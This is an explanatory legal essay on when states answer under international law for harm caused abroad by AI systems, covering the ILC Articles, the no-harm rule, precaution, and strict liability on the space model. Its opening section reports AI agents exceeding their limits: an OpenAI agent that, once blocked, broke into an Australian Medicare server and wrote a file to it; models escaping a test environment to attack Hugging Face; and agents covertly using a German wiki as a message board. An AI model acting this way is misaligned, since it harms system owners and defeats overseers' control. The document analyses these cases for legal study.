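# State responsibility and liability for harms from advanced AI systems

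## How international law makes a state answer for harm

State responsibility is the branch of international law that applies when a state breaks an obligation it owes to others. It determines whether the conduct counts as the state's own, what the state must then do, and who may hold it to account. State liability, by contrast, is a duty to compensate for harm even where the state broke no rule, and it exists only where a treaty creates it or states come to accept a new rule. Both bear on artificial intelligence because a system that a company trains and runs in one country can cause damage in another, as happened in 2026 between the United States and Australia.

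On 18 June 2026, researchers at the American company OpenAI set an internal model to gather information about public spending on medicines. The model was working as an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on computers with little supervision. When websites blocked its requests, it tried other routes, one of which led into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At the portal, it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained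 a list of files, then wrote a small test file to the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, first looked at the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after it was sent. Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) records him calling the situation "obviously unacceptable" and saying he had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the way the company had given notice. He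 set up a taskforce, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee and promised to seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics, but Smalley and Greig (2026) wrote in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that it contained private information, though they did not say that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. They also reported breaches at the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health.

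OpenAI's agents also intruded on systems outside Australia. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were behind it. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. Reuters reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) that OpenAI agents had been using a German-language wiki as a message board since May, making more than 15,000 edits.

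The measures in Albanese's opening statement all concerned the company or Australia's own agencies and laws, and he announced no claim against the United States. Whether Australia would have had a claim depends on rules that lawyers developed long before AI agents existed.

### The 2001 Articles and their weight

The main text is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), or the 2001 Articles for short, a set of 59 articles that the International Law Commission adopted after working on state responsibility since the mid-1950s. The United Nations General Assembly elects the Commission's 34 jurists to put international law into written form and propose developments in it, but the Commission cannot legislate. The General Assembly has commended the Articles to governments several times, but states have never turned them into a treaty.

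The articles bind states only so far as they record customary international law, the rules that hold for all states because states follow them in practice and accept them as law. The textbook chapter *State Responsibility* says the rules of this field are mainly customary. The International Law Commission described its own work as part codification and part "progressive development", and an article that codifies existing law carries more weight than one that develops it. Article 1, under which every internationally wrongful act of a state entails its responsibility, is among the most secure rules in international law. The Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) support it with a 1938 ruling of the Permanent Court of International Justice, several judgments of its successor, the International Court of Justice, and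 a series of arbitrations going back to 1901. Article 48, on claims by states that were not themselves injured, had much less practice behind it.

The Articles contain only secondary rules, which govern what happens after a state breaches an obligation. Primary rules set out what states must do or refrain from doing, for example, that they must not use force against one another. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the project its structure, insisted on keeping the two kinds separate. A government with a complaint about AI therefore has to base its claim on a primary rule from a treaty or from custom, though that rule need not mention AI.

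### What makes an act wrongful

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is the legal test for whether the conduct of a person, body or machine counts as the conduct of a state. The conduct of ministries, courts and armies is attributable because they are organs of the state, even when they exceed their authority. The conduct of private people and companies normally is not, unless the state has given them governmental powers, instructs or controls what they do, or later adopts the conduct as its own. Albanese traced the Medicare episode to a task set by the research team of OpenAI, a private company. A claim that the intrusion itself was an act of the United States would probably fail on attribution.

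Australia could still have a case, because an omission also counts as conduct. If the United States owed Australia a duty to take reasonable care over AI systems run from American territory, and its authorities did not take that care, the failure would be the American government's own. Australia would not have to attribute the agent's behaviour to anyone, but it would have to show what the duty required and how the United States fell short, which is in some ways harder.

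Under Article 12, a state breaches an obligation when its conduct does not conform to what the obligation requires, whatever the obligation's origin. The obligation must bind the state at the time of the act, so a treaty on AI concluded in 2027 would not apply to the events of June 2026. Whether an act is wrongful depends only on international law. Most legislatures have only begun to regulate AI, but a government cannot defend itself by arguing that it had no statute on the matter, or that its statutes allowed what happened.

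State responsibility does not generally require that the state meant harm or that anyone suffered it, though people trained in domestic law tend to expect both elements. Whether either is needed depends on the primary rule that the state is said to have broken. Genocide requires a specific intent. The no-harm rule, under which a state must not let anyone use its territory to cause significant harm to other states, requires damage. But a state that has promised by treaty to enact a uniform law breaks that promise by failing to enact it, and the other parties need not show any loss. Similarly, if an AI treaty required states to report serious incidents, a government that withheld a report would be in breach even if the incident had hurt nobody.

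The timing of the breach also differs. Under Article 14, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. However carelessly a government supervises its AI companies, it therefore does not breach a pure duty of prevention until the harm occurs. This is one reason some lawyers prefer duties to license, inspect or notify, which a state can breach before any harm occurs.

### Consequences and defences

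A responsible state acquires new duties, and the old obligation continues to bind it. It must stop the conduct if it is still going on and, where circumstances call for it, offer assurances that there will be no repetition. It must also make full reparation for the injury, which under the 2001 Articles can take three forms:

- Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the wrong, unless this is materially impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit.
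- Compensation covers the financially assessable damage that restitution leaves, including lost profits if the claimant can establish them.
- Satisfaction is for injury that neither of these can make good, and may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology.

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States were responsible for the Medicare intrusion. By September there was no ongoing intrusion to stop. Restitution would have meant deleting a test file and fixing a server vulnerability, which Services Australia had already begun to fix. Compensation might cover the forensic investigation and some staff time, a small sum for two rich countries. The United States could ask for a reduction under Article 39, which takes account of negligence by the injured state (the state whose rights were breached or on whose territory the harm fell). Here, a government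 server had been open to commands from anyone who worked out how to send them. Australia would have stood to gain mainly an acknowledgement and some assurance about future agents. The sums could be very large with a different target, but the claim would have the same structure.

The Articles also list six circumstances that excuse conduct that would otherwise be wrongful: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that an injured state may take, within limits, to make a wrongdoing state comply with its obligations. Distress covers an official who breaks a rule because there is no other reasonable way to save lives in their care.

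A government facing a claim over a runaway AI system would be most tempted to plead force majeure. This defense applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. The state cannot rely on it if its own conduct brought the situation about or if it had assumed the risk. An AI agent that escapes its developer's controls may well be beyond the government's control at that moment. The government would have more trouble showing that the escape was unforeseen, and each published incident has made this harder. It is also not obvious that the escape made it impossible for the government to supervise the developer in the preceding months.

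A state that broke into foreign servers to shut down an AI agent attacking its power grid might plead necessity, arguing that this was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. Tribunals have kept this defence narrow, and it fails if the act seriously impairs an essential interest of the other state. None of the six defences covers a breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which states may never depart, such as the ban on genocide. Even when a defence succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate for material loss.

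### Responsibility for a wrong, liability for harm

An AI system may cause serious damage abroad even if the government of the state where it was developed did everything that could reasonably be expected. That state has broken no rule, so the injured state has no claim under the 2001 Articles. The International Law Commission deliberately left such cases out. It accepted that states sometimes owe compensation for lawful acts, as when they take private property for a public purpose, but it treated the duty to pay as a primary rule, which has to be established first. Under such a rule, the state would commit a wrong only if it refused to pay.

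The Commission made this split in 1978. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's drafting on liability as special rapporteur from 1997 to 2006, traced the reasoning back to Ago in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. Ago had written in 1970 that responsibility arising from lawful activities, such as space and nuclear activities, had an "entirely different basis", namely risk, and was governed by rules of a different nature. His scheme for wrongful acts was poorly suited to a state that acts lawfully and with due care but still causes significant harm beyond its borders. So the Commission opened a second topic, on international liability for the "injurious consequences" of acts that international law does not prohibit.

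Separating liability from responsibility has a practical purpose. Holding a state responsible means finding that it did wrong and, if the conduct continues, that it must stop. Liability requires neither finding, so a government could go on launching rockets, or hosting AI laboratories, and pay for the accidents. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur on the new topic, wanted regimes that would regulate dangerous activities without banning them.

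States were reluctant to pay on those terms. Quentin-Baxter's successor, Julio Barbosa, at first proposed strict liability for states, a duty to pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Others objected that the activities were lawful. By the mid-1990s, Pemmaraju recounts, Barbosa had shifted strict liability to the operator and left the state liable only if it failed to exercise due diligence, the standard of reasonable effort to prevent harm. The Commission had by then separated prevention from compensation. It completed articles on prevention in 2001 and principles on the allocation of loss in 2006, but its decades of work produced no general rule of state liability.

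### Three patterns of harm

Which states might have to answer for harm from an AI system depends first on who was using it. At the New York press conference, a journalist asked Albanese whether a state actor was behind the agent, which was the right legal question. Most cases follow one of three patterns: a state uses the system, a company causes the harm, or an outsider misuses the system.

In state use, a government runs the system. For example, an intelligence service might set an agent to copy files from a foreign ministry, and the agent might also disable a hospital network. The state whose service ran the agent is most obviously responsible. Another state may also be responsible if it knowingly helped with the wrongful act, or directed and controlled it. If two governments run a system jointly, both may be responsible, since the same conduct can be attributed to several states. An official's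 conduct is attributed to the state even when the official disregards orders. Whether the same is true of a machine that disregards orders depends on more detailed rules of attribution.

In company harm, the Medicare pattern, a private developer or operator runs a system that does damage abroad, with no government behind it. The states that could be responsible are the host states, those on whose territory or under whose jurisdiction the system is developed or run. They would answer for their own lack of care. There may be several host states, because a company can have its headquarters in one country, train its model in another and rent servers in a third.

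The Commission faced a similar difficulty in the 1980s, after the Bhopal gas disaster. The chemical plant was in India, but an American company, Union Carbide, controlled it. In 1989 Barbosa proposed that the state of origin should be accountable only if it knew, or had the means of knowing, that the activity carried a risk of cross-border harm. A later version presumed that the state knew unless there was evidence to the contrary. According to Pemmaraju, this did not satisfy the developing countries, which often could not assess hazards that a foreign multinational managed. A small country that hosts a data centre for a foreign AI company could make the same complaint today with some justification, because it may not know what is running on the servers.

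In outsider misuse, someone other than the developer causes the harm, as when a criminal group in one country uses a model built by a company in another to attack hospitals in a third. The state where the group operates may be responsible if it did not take reasonable care to stop the group. A state that instructed or controlled the group would be responsible for the attack as its own act. The developer's host state may also be responsible if it should have made the company guard against such misuse, and the state where the servers were located might be too. If the model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the developer cannot recall it, and the developer's host state could have done little after the release.

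In all three patterns, each state is responsible for its own breaches of its own obligations. Where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 allows the injured state to invoke the responsibility of each, though it may not recover more than its loss. Misuse by outsiders will often fall outside Article 47 because the states involved will have committed different wrongs. For example, one may have failed to police a gang and another to regulate a company. The Articles give much less guidance on how to divide compensation between those two states.

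## The view that existing law already obliges states to prevent AI harm

Australia would have needed a primary rule to base a claim on, and many international lawyers think one already existed. On this view, the general duties that states owe each other apply to whatever people do within a state's territory, including training and running AI. A government could therefore be in breach today even if it has never signed a treaty on AI.

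*AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, an essay on the legal website Just Security, argues that most rules of international law carry over to new technology because they concern conduct, not tools. The International Court of Justice took this approach to weapons, holding that the ban on the use of force and the laws of war apply to weapons of any kind. A few rules do single out a technology, such as those on radio broadcasting, but lawyers can apply most of the others to AI by interpretation. The essay describes an AI treaty as "not a given". Treaties take years, and AI may have changed by the time one is ready. States might also weaken existing standards to reach agreement. This second argument seems better, because a government that had signed a weak AI treaty could claim that it owed no more than the treaty required.

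States have handled cyber operations in much this way. Several have published statements on how they think existing law applies, and experts have worked out the details. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* describes one group of these experts, the Oxford Process, whose members include Harold Koh, a former chief lawyer of the US State Department. Its statements, on subjects such as health care and elections, each drew more than 100 signatures, and it plans to take up AI. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) urged international legal efforts to regulate AI in response to warnings from the heads of technology companies.

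Few people dispute that international law applies to AI. Coco and Dias (2024) wrote in *'Handle with Care'* that no one had seriously questioned this, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have agreed that international law governs lethal autonomous weapons. It is harder to find a duty specific enough for a state to breach, and the main candidate is the no-harm rule.

### The no-harm rule from 1928 to 2001

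McIntyre (2020), in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*, traces the rule to the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when governments came to expect each other to take reasonable measures to protect foreign visitors and their property. A host government had to guard foreigners against private criminals and prosecute those who harmed them. The duty thus covered private wrongdoing from the beginning, which matters for AI because private companies develop most of the advanced systems.

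A more general statement came in 1928, in a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over the island of Palmas in the western Pacific. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Island of Palmas (or Miangas)*, Spain had ceded the island to the United States by treaty, while the Dutch said they had exercised sovereignty there for more than 200 years. The arbitrator, Max Huber, gave limited weight to discovery and asked who had actually displayed authority over the island. He wrote that sovereignty requires states to "protect within their territory the rights of other States". Neither side had complained of cross-border harm, so the case did not settle how much care a state owes. But Huber's remark did supply a rationale for the duty, which is that a state claiming exclusive control of a territory must protect other states' rights there.

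The facts of the Trail Smelter arbitration were much closer to those of an AI accident. A private company ran a metal smelter at Trail, British Columbia, near the American border, and its sulphur dioxide fumes damaged crops, trees and soil in Washington State. In 1935, Canada agreed to pay the United States $350,000, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The two governments also set up a tribunal of an American, a Canadian and a Belgian, according to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). In 1938, the arbitrators awarded a further $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to the legal database InforMEA. In 1941, they found no new damage, but they ordered the smelter to cause none in future and set rules for its operation. The case is famous for the principle they stated, that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that fumes cause injury in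 another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing".

The award is a narrower precedent than its fame suggests. As McIntyre points out, the governments had already settled the question of Canada's responsibility, so the arbitrators had little need to consider what care Canada owed. They also wrote only about fumes, not harm in general. Still, Canada had to answer for a private company's operations, as the United States would in a claim over the Medicare breach.

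In *Corfu Channel* (1949), a British claim against Albania, the International Court of Justice held more broadly that every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate other states' rights. The duty protects rights of every kind, but it applies only if the host state knows of the violation. The Court repeated this wording in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, when it described prevention as a customary rule.

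The International Law Commission (2001) then put the duty into its Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities. Article 3 requires the state where an activity takes place to take "all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm", or at least to minimise the risk. The Commission decided against listing hazardous activities because it thought that fast-moving technology would soon make a list out of date, and that the risk depends mostly on how and where people carry out an activity. It expressly included activities that rarely cause harm but cause grave harm when they do. Both choices strengthen the case for applying the articles to AI.

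The articles also limit what an injured state can demand. It has a right to take part in decisions about managing a shared risk, but it cannot veto the activity. A failure to prevent harm does not make the activity itself unlawful. Australia could have asked for talks on how American companies control their agents, but not for a halt to AI development. Where several states have jurisdiction, the articles give priority to the one on whose territory the activity takes place. For AI, this seems to favour the country where the servers run over the one where the company has its head office.

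The articles are not a treaty, and Pemmaraju records that the General Assembly only took note of them. But McIntyre considers the rule behind them to be beyond question as customary law, at least for environmental damage. Yet he finds very few rulings that a state has broken it, even in disputes over rivers, where the damage tends to be obvious and its source easy to identify. He attributes this partly to vague wording, which leaves unclear how much care states owe and which harms count. A claimant would have a harder case over an AI agent that reached a foreign server through several countries than over a polluted river.

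### Knowledge and risk

Coco and Dias apply these precedents to AI in a 2021 chapter. They treat due diligence as a standard of conduct that is part of many separate obligations, and distinguish the *Corfu Channel* duty from the no-harm rule because different facts trigger each.

Under *Corfu Channel*, a host state is responsible only if it knew or should have known that someone was using its territory to violate another state's rights. Coco and Dias argue that a government can't avoid responsibility by saying AI is too unpredictable for anyone to have foreseen a particular failure, because AI systems are well known to fail in situations for which their developers did not train them. For example, they argue that if a government lets companies on its territory use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad that the software was not trained to recognise, it should have known that the software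 could violate the rights of those people and their state.

This argument may be too broad. If general knowledge that AI fails were enough, every host state would always have the required knowledge, and the word "knowingly" would be redundant. A tribunal would probably require more specific knowledge, in which case the date of an incident would matter. The Medicare intrusion in June 2026 came about a month before OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face. The American government could plead ignorance more easily about that intrusion than about any similar incident in the autumn.

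Knowledge matters less under the no-harm rule, where Coco and Dias think the existence of a risk is enough to trigger the duty. The activity may be lawful, and the harm need only be significant, meaning more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The care required rises with the possible damage, so even a slight chance of malfunction in a nuclear power plant's AI calls for the utmost care. States must also keep up with scientific developments.

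But Coco and Dias hold that a state breaches the no-harm rule only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate for it. The compensation condition is odd, since it would let a careless government cure its breach by paying. The requirement that harm occur matches Article 14 of the 2001 Articles on state responsibility, though Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, argues that harm is not an element of the wrongful act.

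### Lost data, disinformation and economic damage

The main objection to relying on the no-harm rule is that it developed around physical and environmental damage and may not cover lost data, disinformation or economic loss. The Medicare breach, for example, injured nobody and broke no equipment. The International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles to activities that risk harm "through their physical consequences". The Trail Smelter dispute also suggests caution about claims for economic loss. A joint American and Canadian commission investigated the damage before the arbitration. In its 1931 report, reprinted by the United Nations, the commission allowed compensation for damage to county property but not for lost taxes, lost trade or the lost income of professional people.

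Coco and Dias reply that the rule is older than environmental law, and that early disputes concerned weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. They accept that the Commission confined its articles to physical effects, but they regard this as a practical limit on one drafting project. To support this reading, they quote Quentin-Baxter, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had meant to reduce the topic to ecological questions. The quotation does not fully support their view, because the wider field he had in mind was still "the physical uses of territory".

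Their evidence from practice is mixed too. They list anxiety about a possible nuclear accident, the cost of relocating a population, and revenue lost from drawing a boundary. For the lost revenue, they rely on one judge's separate opinion. They also cite a 1936 convention that requires states to prevent broadcasts that incite war or damage international understanding with false statements. The convention shows that states can treat words as a cross-border harm, but they may have needed a special treaty to do so.

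A state that has lost data might do better to rely on *Corfu Channel*, which concerns violated rights and does not mention physical damage. It would then have to identify which right was violated. Sovereignty is the obvious candidate, but Kreuzer finds that the content of a rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace is still not clear enough. A state complaining of disinformation could invoke the ban on intervention in its internal affairs, but it would have to show coercion, which is difficult when the interference consists of false posts. Kreuzer counts non-physical harm under the no-harm rule and would add many small harms together. He is more cautious about economic harm, which he calls an "emerging category".

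Among governments, Costa Rica has taken the clearest position in favour of the wider rule. In its official statement on cyberspace, it quotes the wording of Article 3 as a customary obligation and extends it to non-physical harm, including disinformation campaigns that hurt individuals. Coco and Dias note that Finland, France and the Netherlands have each described due diligence in the use of information technology as both a principle and an obligation. Their positions support the wider view but do not settle which harms it covers.

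The United States, however, told the United Nations in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation. The United Kingdom, New Zealand and Israel expressed similar doubts about a binding rule for cyberspace in 2020 and 2021. These governments questioned whether the duty applies online at all, which is a broader doubt than whether it covers non-physical harm. Their positions help form customary international law, and the American view matters most for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies.

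The objection does not apply to much of the harm AI could do. An agent that shut down a hospital network or a power grid could kill people, which is physical harm by any definition. Disinformation is at the other extreme, and a duty to prevent it has little support beyond Costa Rica's statement and the 1936 convention. The Medicare breach is closer to disinformation than to a hospital or grid shutdown.

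### A duty to regulate against extinction

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They reason that precaution is a general principle of international law and that the right to life requires states to act on it, even when the people threatened are abroad. This duty would bind states before any harm occurs, which matters because a rule that states can break only after harm has occurred cannot prevent extinction.

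The precautionary principle applies to dangers that science has not established. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, states agreed that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Treaties on climate, the oceans and biodiversity contain similar wording. Druzin and colleagues also cite agreements on chemicals and food safety to show that the principle has spread beyond the environment. They consider AI a natural case for it because experts disagree about whether the threat exists. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They compare this situation to that of small island states, whose spokesman said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," during the climate negotiations of 1991.

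Much of the evidence against their view is in their own footnotes. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that the precautionary principle still had no authoritative formulation outside environmental law. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general or customary rule. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a trend towards its becoming customary law. The tribunal did say in 2024 that states must apply a precautionary approach, but it was discussing greenhouse gases and the sea.

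Some lawyers also read the principle as permitting early regulation but not requiring it. A state could cite it in defending against a trade-law complaint, for instance, but would not be obliged to regulate. The chamber's 2011 ruling treated precaution as part of due diligence, which applies once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". On that reading, a government that already owes a duty of care cannot ignore a plausible danger because scientists disagree about it. This would give Druzin and colleagues most of what they want without a free-standing principle, but only where that duty exists. They also raise a stronger version, under which developers would have to prove a system safe before selling it. They concede that this lacks sufficient international support, and in *Pulp Mills* the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof.

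Opponents of regulation argue that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks speculative, and some rely on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of precaution. Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein accepts precaution against potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. They add that "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration refers to finding the cheapest way to reduce a risk, not to weighing the risk against the profits of taking it.

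The duty of care comes from the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and several regional treaties protect. The right binds governments, not companies, so its ban on arbitrary killing covers only AI that a state itself designs or uses. But governments must also protect people from others, and Druzin and colleagues base their argument on this positive duty. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, has said that states must respond with due diligence to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and may violate the right even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the positive duty to waste sites, reservoirs and natural disasters, so a government would have difficulty arguing that the duty excludes threats from AI.

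Existing precedents show that a remote threat can fall within the right to life, but not yet that a government violates that right by failing to deal with a threat as uncertain as AI. In one line of cases, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people, and extinction by AI would not meet that test. Druzin and colleagues prefer the cases on dangerous activities, which have no such requirement, but the leading ones reached the court after the harm had happened, in an explosion, a mudslide or a flood. They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. The Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders.

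Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights to argue that states' obligations extend across borders. The court said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on their territory. Druzin and colleagues think this "clearly" applies to AI. Other authorities interpret states' obligations to people abroad more narrowly. Human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction, and governments disagree about how far that extends. Costa Rica's position is that it covers anyone whose enjoyment of a right the state effectively controls, wherever they are. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant does not bind it outside its own territory, and it never joined the American Convention that the Inter-American Court interprets. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), the European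 Court rejected claims by six young Portuguese people over the emissions of other European countries, holding that the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction.

The argument about extinction may not need this step, because a system capable of killing everyone would kill the host state's own residents, whom the state must protect on any reading of the treaties. The limits on jurisdiction matter more for smaller disasters in which an AI system kills people only in other countries. They may also prevent foreigners from bringing a case, even where the government has failed to protect its own people.

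Even if states have a duty to act, a claimant must still show which measures it requires. The European Court has said that rules for dangerous activities must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision. Druzin and colleagues say that states should assess AI risks continuously and legislate to deter threats to life, but they expressly leave open what form AI regulation should take. Courts also leave governments a margin of discretion over the means. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems. Druzin and colleagues say that the Act does not directly confront extinction, but they do not say whether the EU's member states are therefore in breach. A government with no rules at all would be easy to challenge, but one with weak rules could answer that it had chosen its means, and the right to life does not yet provide a standard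 for judging that choice.

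## The view that states should pay even when they took care

When an AI system causes damage abroad despite its host state's reasonable care, the victims bear the loss, though they were no more at fault than the state. Some lawyers would shift that loss to the state through strict liability. States have accepted strict liability in one field, outer space, where a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground.

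### Why reasonable care may not be enough

Some activities remain dangerous even when people take care. The book chapter *Standards of Liability* summarises the work of the legal scholar L. F. E. Goldie, who thought that operators of technologies such as nuclear power and space flight might never reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that countries might reasonably want these activities anyway. Strict liability lets them go ahead on condition that someone compensates the victims.

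Suppose the AI systems run from one country have a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage abroad, and that every reasonable precaution would cut the chance to 0.1%. The precautions reduce the expected loss from $500 million a year to $50 million. Under a due diligence rule, a careful state pays none of the remaining $50 million, so foreigners in effect subsidise its AI industry by that amount. Under strict liability the state pays, which gives it a reason to ask whether the industry is worth the extra cost and to look for precautions that no court would think to require.

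Victims also have trouble proving carelessness when only the developer understands the system. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, attributes this difficulty to opaque models, systems that keep changing after release, and long chains of companies between the developer and the person harmed. An injured state would also struggle to find out what another state's regulators knew and did. Strict liability would spare it that inquiry, though it would still have to prove that the AI system caused the damage.

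Strict liability is also arguably fairer, because those who gain from a risk should pay for the harm it causes. Goldie added that no state should be able to impose a serious risk on an equally sovereign state without its consent. Since international law can seldom forbid the activity, it should at least require the state that creates the risk to pay. By the same reasoning, the case for strict liability is weaker when states share control of an activity and its benefits, as they are supposed to do with deep seabed mining.

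AI is somewhere in between. A few companies in a few countries build most of the advanced systems, and other states have almost no say in how they do it. But people in those states also use the systems, usually by choice. A country whose hospitals run on American AI has accepted some risk, unlike Canada when a Soviet satellite fell on its territory.

The answer is equally mixed under American law on abnormally dangerous activities. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary that *Standards of Liability* quotes, courts should consider whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk and how great the harm is likely to be. Both factors might well support treating the most capable AI agents as abnormally dangerous. But courts should also consider whether the activity is in common use and how valuable it is to the community, and those factors favour AI companies.

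### How the space rules work

According to the European Space Agency, the Soviet Union proposed in 1962 to reserve all space activities for states. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allowed companies to operate in space, but under Article VI (reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*), states bear "international responsibility" for national activities there, including those of "non-governmental entities". The appropriate state must also provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities.

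Article VI departs substantially from the ordinary rules of attribution, though lawyers disagree about how far. On the traditional reading, a state is responsible for everything its companies do in space. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds* describes a narrower alternative, under which a state is responsible only for activities that the general rules already attribute to it. That reading makes the words about non-governmental entities almost redundant, but even then the state must license and supervise its companies.

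A version of Article VI for AI would have given the United States a clear duty to supervise OpenAI's agents. On the traditional reading, the United States would also have been responsible for the Medicare intrusion as if it had carried out the intrusion itself. Australia would still have had to identify an obligation that the intrusion breached, because Article VI concerns responsibility. The duty to pay without a breach comes from Article VII of the same treaty and from the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), usually called the Liability Convention. The convention opened for signature in 1972.

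Under the Convention, the duty to pay falls on the "launching State". A state qualifies if it launches the object, procures the launch, or if the launch takes place from its territory or facility. One satellite can therefore have several launching States. If a government buys a place for its satellite on another country's rocket, and the rocket is launched from a base in a third country, all three countries are launching States.

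The standard of liability depends on where the damage occurs. For damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, a launching state is "absolutely liable", and the claimant need not show that anyone was careless. For damage in space to another state's space object, the launching state pays only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault. This fits Goldie's point about consent, since satellite operators, unlike people on the ground, have chosen a risky business.

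A launching state can escape absolute liability only to the extent that it proves the claimant's side caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. It loses that defence if its own activity broke international law. The Convention provides no defence for sabotage by outsiders and sets no limit on compensation, which must put the victim in the condition that would have existed without the damage.

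When several states launch an object jointly, the injured state can recover the whole sum from any of them, and the one that pays can seek contributions from the rest. If objects launched by two states collide and the debris hits a third state, the two launching states divide the compensation according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was at fault.

Governments present claims to each other through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. Victims need not sue in the launching state's courts first. If a year of negotiation fails, either government may demand a claims commission of three people, one from each side and a chair they choose together. A government cannot block the commission by refusing to appoint its member, because the chair then decides alone. The decision is binding only if both governments have agreed that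 it will be; otherwise, it is a recommendation they must consider in good faith.

### Cosmos 954

The best-known claim under these rules concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. The Soviet Union put it into orbit on 18 September 1977. On 24 January 1978, it re-entered the atmosphere over western Canada and broke up, scattering debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

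The Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), which includes the Canadian statement of claim, records that the Soviet Union had given no warning. Later that day, the Soviet ambassador said that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry and that any pollution would be insignificant. He offered to send specialists, but the Canadians said they urgently needed answers about the reactor, some of which they received only in March and May.

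Canada's armed forces and its atomic energy regulator, with American help, searched and cleaned up until mid-October. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some lethally. The operation cost almost C$14 million, but Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall*, an analysis in the McGill Law Journal, explains that Canada left out what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway, and did not ask for interest.

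Canada relied mainly on absolute liability under the Convention. It argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, that this was "damage to property", and that the search and clean-up were a reasonable response. It did not allege that the satellite had killed anyone or destroyed a building. Canada also called the intrusion a violation of its sovereignty, and argued that absolute liability for highly dangerous activities had become a general principle of law, which would bind states even without a treaty.

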